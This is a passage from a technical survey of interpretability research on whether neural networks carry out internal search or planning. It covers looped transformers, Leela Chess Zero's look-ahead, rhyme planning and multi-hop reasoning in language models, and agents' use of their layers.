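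They also compared LLaMA-7B prompted with examples to LLaMA-7B trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The prompted and trained models ranked possible next words differently. The order of the examples strongly affected the prompted model's answers, but it makes no difference to gradient descent when every step uses all the examples. Versions of gradient descent that do depend on order were still less sensitive to it than the prompted model.

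This is good evidence against the claim that prompting is generally equivalent to training, but weaker evidence against the claim that transformers take gradient steps on a small model hidden in their activations. Those steps can also depend on the order of the input, because each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Shen and colleagues could also test only a few guesses about where the hidden model might be.

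The most direct recent evidence comes from *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They gave 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states, each of which produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how likely each hidden state is. The language models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the language models' predictions in all 75 settings.

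Dai and colleagues then patched activations in one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B. The most effective patches used the predictions of a simple rule based on only the last few symbols, with weights adjusted to fit the sequence so far. The researchers conclude that language models seem to learn approximations that resemble gradient descent, and don't carry out optimal, iterative inference. The patches show that the model uses information like the rule's predictions, but not that successive layers perform gradient steps, since a direct least-squares calculation could produce nearly the same rule.

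The experiments also confirmed that probes can mislead. When the task required tracking the hidden states, probes could read the states' probabilities from the first three layers, but replacing the entire activation at those layers (patching) did not redirect the prediction. Patching also failed throughout in another model, OLMo-2-1B, even though probes succeeded.

A language model may also have several methods available. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The models either memorised these processes or learned a method that worked on new ones, depending partly on how many processes the set contained. The two approaches used different circuits. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that the theory remains unsettled even for the simple functions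 that transformers are known to learn from prompts.

### Optimization without planning

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for trained models that themselves search. The name partly fits, because the layers reduce an error that the designers didn't program them to reduce. But the models' objective is only to fit the data in the prompt. They don't compare actions or possible futures, unlike the Sokoban network, which compares routes for a box and acts on one.

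Of the five marks of search, these models clearly have the first two, because they repeat a step that builds on earlier results. They lack the third, since gradient descent improves a single estimate of w rather than choosing between several. Their objective would be hard to replace. Changing the y values in the prompt changes the prediction, but the model still minimises squared error. That objective appears only in the form of the update, so making the model minimise a different kind of error would require changing the update in every layer.

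Prompts that contain scored answers come closer to search. People can ask a language model for several answers, score them, and put the answers and scores into the next prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) found that models then shift their output towards the high-scoring answers, and that attention to an answer correlates strongly with its score. The paper compares this to policy gradient, a training method that makes rewarded actions more likely, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The whole procedure is a search, but a forward pass need not generate or evaluate any answers itself to favour the best ones, because the prompt supplies both the answers and their scores.

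## Models built to repeat their layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on the same text. Its designers build in the repetition, as in the recurrent networks that solve mazes and Sokoban, so researchers have to find out what each repetition computes.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, describe such a model in three parts. The first turns the text into an initial state h₀, which is a list of numbers for each token. A block of layers, F, then updates the state T times, and the last part turns the final state into a prediction. Each use of the block is a loop, and loop t computes

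hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, e).

Here e stands for input injection, which feeds the original input back in at every loop, either by adding it to the state or by placing the two side by side. Without it, the state has to carry all the information about the text that the remaining computation needs. Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two ordinary layers, then a looped block of four, then two more ordinary layers. With 32 loops, it performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation using the weights of eight layers.

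Computation inside the loops leaves no text for people to read. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses loops that would hide some or all of its reasoning, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

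### Loops that settle into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on maths word problems. In Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with loops added after its original training, the state after each layer soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. In the fourth, Ouro, it kept drifting.

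The three models that settle still compute something in every loop, because each layer has its own fixed point. For example, a block might have two layers, one that adds 3 to a number and one that halves it. Starting from 0, the number goes to 3 and then 1.5 in the first loop, and to 4.5 and then 2.25 in the second. Over many loops, these two values approach 6 and 3. By then each loop starts and ends at about 3, although the layers are still adding and halving.

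Attention settles along with the state. How much attention a layer pays to each token depends only on the layer's weights and its input. The weights are the same in every loop, so if the input hardly changes, the attention can't change much either. Blayney and colleagues prove that

change in attention ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in the layer's input,

where B is a limit on the size of the input, κ measures the size of the weights that produce queries and keys, and d is the length of each query. No such limit applies between two layers of an ordinary transformer, because their weights differ. The measurements agreed with the proof. Each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention in other loops. This was true even of Ouro over eight loops, though its attention drifted later.

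To explain why some models settle, the researchers used a simplified equation for the state,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + (everything else),

in which the matrix A determines how much of the old state survives into the next loop. The spectral radius of A is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which determines whether repeated multiplication by A shrinks or enlarges a list of numbers in the long run. In the two-layer example it is ½, so the distance from the fixed point halves with every loop, from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75. If the radius is 1, old differences need not fade. This is the case without input injection, because the residual stream passes the whole state on and only adds to it. Input injection mixes the state with the input through learned weights, and the usual starting values for these weights make the radius less than 1 in a wide enough model.

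Training kept the radius below 1 in the models measured. It was 0.48 in the looped Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar models, and 0.24 in Huginn. The Huginn figure means little because the equation doesn't describe that model, which rescales its state after every layer. For the others, the equation leaves out the attention and perceptron layers, which could in principle keep the state changing.

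A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the radius matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number in small versions of Parcae, trained them with at most 16 loops and ran them for up to 128. With the number set to 0.25, the predictions stayed about as good after 16 loops. With it set to 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

These loops are much larger than an add-and-compare step. Ordinary transformers tend to do different jobs at different depths, such as spreading information between tokens early on and refining the prediction near the end. In Ouro and Parcae, each loop goes through roughly the same series of jobs as a comparable ordinary model over its whole depth. So even when every loop does the same thing, each may be a long series of operations, and any repeated step of a search could be a small part of that series or absent from it.

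### Loops that change almost nothing

It's unclear whether a loop that barely changes the state should count as a step of search. The third pass of Bellman-Ford on the toll-road graph performed the same operation as the earlier passes but only confirmed the costs they had found. A loop after the state settles might be doing the same kind of checking, or it might be doing nothing related to the problem. Since a repeated step has to build on earlier results, only the loops before the state settles can provide evidence of one.

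Some common tests mostly measure the later loops. One skips a loop to see whether the answer changes, and another compares the computation in successive loops. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, point out that once a model has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop is always harmless and successive loops look alike, whatever happened earlier. They trained 64 small looped transformers until they made no mistakes on inputs of familiar lengths. On longer inputs, some models got every answer right and others got none right. In all 50 models that solved enough of the longer inputs to be tested, skipping one loop left every solved example correct, so the test couldn't distinguish models that had learned a general method from those that had not.

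The same property can help developers train these models. Ma (2026) notes in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that the path to a fixed point matters less as the state gets closer to it, so developers can ignore the earlier loops when calculating how to change the weights. Those earlier loops are important, however, for identifying an algorithm.

A trained loop may also change an answer that is already correct. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recursive network that solves Sudoku puzzles. Once the network had solved a hard puzzle, further repetitions didn't change the solution. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it often overwrote correct answers and was stable only about 75% of the time. A search that changed the grid only to fix rule violations would stop at a correct solution, so this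 network must be doing something else, at least on puzzles unlike those in its training.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) calls this kind of failure latent overthinking. It proposes fixing it with a connection between loops that learns how much of each update to accept and which earlier results to keep. A model with 7 million parameters and this connection solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps.

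### Progress per loop

Zhang and colleagues studied the early loops using tasks in which every intermediate result has a known right answer. In one task, each symbol stands for a way of rearranging four objects, and the model must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements up to each position. It could do this quickly by combining neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, doubling the distance covered each time as in path merging. It could also work from left to right.

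To tell these methods apart, the researchers recorded the loop after which the answer at each position stopped changing. Doubling the length of the input should add only about one loop if the model doubles its reach with each loop, but should double the number of loops if the model works from left to right. The models worked from left to right, and their speed depended on how many loops they had during training.

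| Loops in training for n symbols | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

The models learned to work about as slowly as their training allowed. But on the easier task of parity, which is deciding whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, models solved at least one position per loop however many loops they had. Models trained with a mixture of demands worked at intermediate speeds.

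If the answers spread at a fixed speed, more loops should let a model finish an input that it would otherwise leave incomplete. Some models had trained with about eight loops for inputs of 32 symbols. On inputs of this length, they got 69% of positions right after eight loops, 95% after 12 and 97% after 16. Their accuracy had fallen to 78% by 48 loops, another case of overthinking.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at one position partway through a run. The damage spread only to later positions that the model hadn't yet solved. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the speed they had measured from the answers. This is causal evidence that the model works through the sequence in this order, which the answers alone could not establish.

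It is less clear how far shared weights cause this behaviour. Among models with 12 layers of computation and equal numbers of parameters, those with one set of weights learned a harder version of the task, but those that cycled through three or more sets never did. When extra sets of weights added parameters, the models with separate weights did slightly better than the looped ones.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison on a simpler task. The prompt lists the edges of a ring of 16 nodes in random order, and the model has to predict where a walk of a given number of steps ends. The looped model ran a block of four layers eight times, while the ordinary model had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. At one learning rate, all five training runs of the looped model succeeded and all five of the ordinary model failed. At a lower rate,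 four of the ordinary model's five runs succeeded, so it could represent a solution but was harder to train.

The successful models differed internally. In most runs of the looped model, probes could read the nodes of the walk in order, about one per loop. In the ordinary model, probes on a four-step walk generally found none of the nodes after the start in the first 24 layers, then found all of them in quick succession, mostly between layers 26 and 30. Someone who expected steady progress across the layers might conclude from the early ones that the model wasn't following the path. The ordinary model's progress was more even when the researchers also trained some of its intermediate layers to give the answer.

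When the looped model had only four loops for an eight-step walk, it took several steps per loop. One loop therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to one step, even in a model that follows the path. In one run with 16 loops, the model reached the right answer although probes never detected nodes two to seven. It may have used a shortcut or stored those nodes in a form that linear probes can't detect.

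Patching confirmed that the state affects the rest of the walk. The researchers copied in the state at the answer position from a run that had started at a different node of the same ring, then ran the remaining loops. When they copied it after the second loop, two of three trained models always completed the copied walk. The third did so only when they copied it after the sixth loop. A harder test used a state from a different ring. If the state contained only the current node, the model should follow the edges in its own prompt from that node. Only one of five models did this. In the others, the state probably contained more than the current position, or stored the position in a form tied to the original ring.

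None of these models has to search. Every node in the ring has one outgoing edge, so a model following it never has to choose between candidates. The same is true of climbing a tree towards its root. The walk is useful because researchers know what should happen at every step.

### Tracing training examples to particular loops

Kaissis and colleagues approached the same problem through the training data. An existing method, TracIn, estimates how much training on one example helped a model with another. It uses each example's gradient, which lists how each weight would have to change to reduce the error on that example. If the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, training on one should help with the other. TracIn multiplies the two gradients weight by weight, adds up the products, and repeats this at several points in training.

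In a looped model, each weight contributes to the answer once per loop, so its gradient is a sum with one part for each loop. Write g(z) for the gradient of a training example z, and φₜ(z′) for the part of a test example's gradient that comes from loop t. Then

g(z) · g(z′) = g(z) · φ₁(z′) + g(z) · φ₂(z′) + … + g(z) · φ_T(z′).

The terms on the right show which loops account for the influence. Kaissis and colleagues call this method step-decomposed influence. They compress the gradients so that it can run on larger models.

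They applied it to a model trained on parity with up to 21 digits and one loop per digit. On the alternating input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four loops, so they examined the state at the answer position, which cycled through four groups of similar values. They then replaced the model's output stage with a table that assigned an answer to each group. The table was right on all new alternating inputs and about 93% of the 40-digit test inputs.

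The alternating input makes a cycle of four fairly likely, because a program that read one digit per loop and remembered that digit and the parity so far would cycle through (0, even), (1, odd), (0, odd) and (1, even). The result on other inputs is more informative, because it suggests the four groups capture most of what the model uses to answer. The table still misses something, since the model itself was right on all the test inputs.

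In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, almost all the influence of training examples fell on the last few loops, however many loops the model ran. The last loop usually accounted for at least half the total. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model counts its loops and detects when it is near the end. The same pattern could arise without a counter if the model's state converges. For example, if each loop halves the effect of earlier changes, the last loop has half the influence, the one before it a quarter, and the last four together about 94%. The method for measuring influence also checks only whether gradients agree, so it can't show by itself that removing a training example would change what a loop does.

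### One block, two kinds of step

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the same weights can do different things. Wu and colleagues trained models with a two-layer block to follow a path for eight steps, using either eight or six loops. Training rewarded only the final answer. Applying the output stage after every loop showed how far along the path each model had got. With eight loops, some trajectories advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two. With six loops, progress was irregular. Both kinds of model stayed at the right node after reaching it, even when they ran for longer.

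Only the state entering the block changes between loops, so Wu and colleagues tested whether they could control the next step by editing it. They froze the weights of a six-loop model and let it find the end of an eight-step path. They then inserted a learned linear map J before one extra loop:

h₇ = F(J(h₆)).

One version of J learned to make the extra loop move one node further, and another to make it move two. On new graphs, the model moved one node further 48.2% of the time without J and 99.6% with the first version. With the second version, it moved two nodes 98.2% of the time. J edits each token's numbers separately, so only the frozen block can look up an edge stored at another token.

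The researchers then used patching to test whether the pattern of an attention head in the block selects which edge to follow. The pattern determines how much the head reads from each token, and the head's output depends on both the pattern and the values it reads. Suppose one run has reached node C, which leads to D in its graph. A second run has reached A, which leads to B, but in the second graph C leads to E. If the pattern selects the edge, copying only the pattern from the first run into the second should make the second answer E, because it now looks up C in its own graph. Copying the head's whole output should make it answer D. Copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the whole output produced D in 80.9%.

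They also ran both versions of J on the same input and swapped the attention patterns in the block's second layer. Giving the one-node run the patterns from the two-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention patterns therefore strongly influence but don't fully determine which step the block takes. The results are averages over three models that the researchers chose because they already showed both speeds, so other models may be harder to control.

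A test on Ouro, one of the looped language models, suggests that this isn't limited to small graphs. The model read sentences about people passing on a letter and had to say who held it after a given number of transfers. Wu and colleagues trained it on up to four transfers with four loops, then froze it and trained a map J on up to eight. With J, the model answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers correctly. When they removed J but copied in the attention patterns J had produced at 16 heads in the last loop, the model still got 248 right. It got none right with neither J nor the copied patterns, and none when they kept J but restored the original patterns. This is strong evidence that J has its effect through attention, though the model had been specially trained for this task.

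Control weakens when the maps are used repeatedly. Applying the one-node map before each of two successive loops gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third loop. The two-node map was down to 23.6% by its third use. Order also affects accuracy, since moving one node and then two succeeded in 65.3% of cases and moving two and then one in 74.5%, although both should end at the same place. After eight loops with a mixture of the maps, accuracy was 10.1%, about the same as guessing at random among ten nodes. Bellman-Ford's step can run any number of times because its output has the same form as its input, but a state edited by J apparently drifts into a form that the block handles less well.

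To test whether J adds a new ability or selects one the block already had, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models that differed only in their labels. One model in each pair received only the final answer, while the other also received the correct node after every loop. They then fitted the same kind of map to each model. Models trained on every step could move one node in 100% of cases but two nodes in only 13.2%. Models trained only on final answers could move one node in 66.5% of cases and two nodes in 50.5%. What J can do therefore depends heavily on what the block learned beforehand, which supports the researchers' view that J mostly selects among existing computations.

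Two loops or layers with the same weights can therefore perform different computations. The computation can also be the same when the weights differ, as in the shortest-path network trained by Nerem and colleagues. To decide whether two loops or layers perform the same step, researchers have to compare what each does to the state it receives.

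## Chess networks and large language models

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built to win games rather than to study planning. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mainly the most promising continuations. The network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and it plays strongly even without tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network with tree search switched off to find out whether it looks ahead by itself.

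The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and attention can carry information between any two squares. With one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The probability it gives a move depends only on the final numbers at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers therefore guessed that the network also stores each future move at that move's squares.

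### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

They tested this with puzzles that have a single winning move. In one, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

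Activation patching needs a second, "corrupted" position for each puzzle. The researchers generated many small random changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. Such a change should matter to a player who looks ahead but seem minor to one who relies on rules of thumb. The researchers then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted position.

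They measured the damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle (excluding the corrupted square and the landing square of the first move) lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example, the most important square in the early layers is the one where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight has to go now.

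Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) seems to connect the third move to the first, often copying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of one kind of piece, with 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The researchers blocked the heads that matched the piece making the third move from reading its landing square. In the example, the rook heads could then no longer carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while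 blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

A probe could also read the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together, these results are good causal evidence that Leela looks ahead in hard puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found a search, because they followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. They also don't know what algorithm the network uses.

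### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since probes could read it from this network only slightly better than from a random one.

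L12H12 responds to a pattern of moves whenever it occurs. In the clearest case, a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else. The head reacted to this sequence in moves one to three, three to five, and five to seven. So the network applies one function at several distances into the future, which is the first of the five marks of search. But a head does all its copying in a single layer, so these applications run in parallel, and none can use another's result. A chess program that works backward would carry a result from the seventh move to the fifth, then the third, then the first, but Cruz doesn't report a chain like this.

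There is better evidence that the network considers alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests each first move gets support from its own follow-up. The network may not compare the lines until the end, where the probabilities must sum to one, so weakening one move strengthens the other. Even then, it would be scoring two candidates by what they lead to and favouring the better one, without repeating a step. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

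Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also found that a newer Leela network handles rival moves largely in parallel. They replaced its layers with approximate copies made of features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as an enemy knight. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. The two lists shared only 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature on one list affected later features on that list far more than those on the other. Some of this separation comes from the network's design, because it computes each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends.

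Their main example seems to contain a repeated step. White's queen can capture on h7 with checkmate because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three layers reduced the probability of the checkmate only from 29% to 23%. Lin and colleagues interpret the features as one function spread across several layers. That would make them partial copies doing the same job, whereas in a search each repetition of a step should start from the result of the previous one.

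The heads that follow piece movements are another possible repeated step. They occur throughout the network, and a search could use one knight head to find where a knight lands and a later one to find where it could go next. Leela's designers made such heads easy to learn, because the network's input includes the squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. Jenner and colleagues disabled all the heads for a piece together, so their experiment can't show whether later heads build on earlier ones. These studies found look-ahead and some evidence of a comparison between lines, but none has found a single step that Leela applies repeatedly to its own results.

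### Correct moves that the last layers override

Even if researchers understood Leela's look-ahead completely, they couldn't always predict its moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected using nearly the same filters.

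The look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the third move's landing square was again unusually important, and L12H12 again carried information back from it. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's second output, which predicts the result of the game, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of cases.

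Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins. When they altered the activations at layer 13 to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the change only uncovered answers the look-ahead had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so bolder play may just suit puzzles. The change also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

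This matters for the fifth mark, which requires the action to follow the score. A researcher who traced Leela's look-ahead to a winning sacrifice would predict the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. The researcher would also be wrong to conclude from the output that the network hadn't computed the right move.

The strength of play after each layer also gives little sign of a search that improves steadily. The moves favoured after layer 5 earned an Elo rating of 993, those after layer 10 earned 1082, and those of the full network earned 2268. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves barely correlated with the final ranking. This doesn't rule out a repeated step, because the logit lens shows only what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. The ordinary transformer that followed a path around a ring also made no visible progress until its last few layers.

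### Planned rhymes

Language models don't have a board with squares for future moves, but a rhyming poem restricts what a later word can be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes a couplet. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, traced which features led to each word, and checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

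In their example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

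The model therefore represents two candidates for the same position in the poem, but the experiments don't identify a score it uses to choose between them. The planning also happens at one point, the line break, and there is no sign of a repeated step like the one that extends the Sokoban network's plans.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also makes it choose earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" must write "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed.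 Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to 40% of the time. Without interference, the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The model seemed to write most of the line without a plan and look back for the rhyme near the end. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. A detector that recognised how a model plans "an accountant" might therefore miss how it plans a couplet.

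Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, proposed simpler ways to test for planning in rhymes and in answers to questions. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching to find where 14 open models keep information about a coming rhyme. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then copied activations between poems with different rhymes, such as one whose first line ends in "fright" and one whose first line ends in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme after they patched all the layers at one position.

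| Model | Patched at the end word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models relied on the first line's end word while generating the second line, even though probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in some of them. In Gemma-3-27B, this reliance shifts from the end word to the line break around layer 30. Patching five attention heads there produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% as often as replacing the line break's entire activation at the best layer.

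The experiment used only five pairs of poems, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is probably too large to be due to chance. It is less clear that the handover is planning, because the five heads could be copying a sound from one token to the next, which would not involve choosing between words or evaluating them.

### Several steps in one forward pass

A question that combines two facts tests more directly whether a language model can build on its own intermediate results. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The second step therefore uses the result of the first, although the model also has a shortcut that links Dallas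 directly to Austin.

Older results suggested that models could do very little of this without writing anything down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without written reasoning, though they sometimes could when one was real. Using invented facts ruled out memorised answers, but a model may store a fact from brief extra training differently from one it was trained on thousands of times.

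More recent models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The 2024 failures are therefore a poor guide to what models can do in one forward pass, but these scores don't show how the models do it.

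A model could find the capital of the state containing Dallas with two look-ups, first the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. If it uses one general mechanism that takes any entity and relation and returns the result, the two look-ups are a repeated step. It might instead have separate mechanisms for finding states and capitals. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) adds another possibility, that the model stores the combined relation, "the capital of the state containing", and never breaks the question into steps. The paper tests for this by looking for Texas, the intermediate entity, in the activations and noting where it appears.

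The evidence so far favours specialised mechanisms. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that different parts of a model handle different phases of the reasoning. It also describes failures in which the model finds the first answer too late. Researchers could correct some of these by back-patching, which copies an activation from a late layer into an earlier one and runs the layers in between again. This would make sense if the second look-up happens in particular layers and the first answer appears only after them. Back-patching would help less if the model could perform that look-up at any layer.

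Even a perfect chain of look-ups isn't a search, because each question has only one state and one capital, so the model has no alternatives to compare. The same is true of climbing a tree from the goal to the root.

### How agents use their layers

Most experiments on language models' internals use short prompts, but models often work as agents that call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Earlier studies of short tasks found that many of a model's deeper layers add little and that skipping some of them does little damage. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, investigated whether this also holds for agents. They analysed four models from the Qwen, GLM and Minimax families, using records of agents doing research, writing code and working with tables.

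Researchers skipped one layer and measured how the contributions of later layers changed, to see how much the layers depend on one another. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer mostly affected a few nearby layers. By the fourth turn, the effects extended through most of the network. The pattern was similar in other tasks and when Qwen processed records that a Minimax model produced.

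Cui and Luo interpret this as agents using more of their depth when the task becomes more complex. But the text also gets longer with every turn, which could explain part of the increase. They recorded the largest change at any token for each pair of layers, and a longer text has more tokens where a large change can occur. Comparing an agent's later turns with equally long texts that require no planning would help separate the two explanations.

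Cui and Luo also compared the direction of each layer's output with the contents of the residual stream. An output in the same direction strengthens what is already there, while one in the opposite direction partly cancels it. In later turns, the layers alternated more often between strengthening and cancelling. This might happen when a model revises a plan or when it clears away information it no longer needs. In the Qwen models, the cancelling mostly ended about 40% of the way through the network, while the predictions didn't settle until more than 90% of the way through. A long period of refinement would leave room for a repeated step, but they didn't test whether successive layers perform the same operation or whether the models compare plans.

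### Search written out over many tokens

None of the language-model studies above found a search within one forward pass. Models that write out their reasoning have much less need of one. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe search as a series of states,

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

where x is the problem. Each state determines which operation comes next, and the process stops at the first state that meets some condition, such as having reached the goal. The number of steps therefore depends on the problem, so a single forward pass, with its fixed number of layers, can't carry out every such search.

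Writing removes this limit because each token adds a forward pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, under idealised conditions, a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate any computation of t steps. A model given the toll-road problem might write that the route through A costs 1 + 10 = 11, that the route through B costs 4 + 2 = 6, and that B is better. This text contains two candidates, a score for each and a choice based on the scores. On a harder problem, the model might try a route, find it blocked and return to an earlier junction.

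This changes how to read older claims that language models search poorly, including the 2024 forecast by Saparov and colleagues. The high Graphwalks scores since then come from models that can reason in writing, so they don't contradict the limits on search in a single pass. A claim about whether a model can search should therefore specify whether the model is allowed to reason in writing.

A reasoning model resembles the complete Leela engine more than Leela's network alone. The engine runs the whole network on one position after another, and a search program selects each position. With enough search, the engine recovers the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues note a similar arrangement in reasoning models, where the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought, and training on successful chains then changes the model. The main difference is that people wrote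 Leela's search program, while a reasoning model itself determines, token by token, whether to continue, compare or go back.

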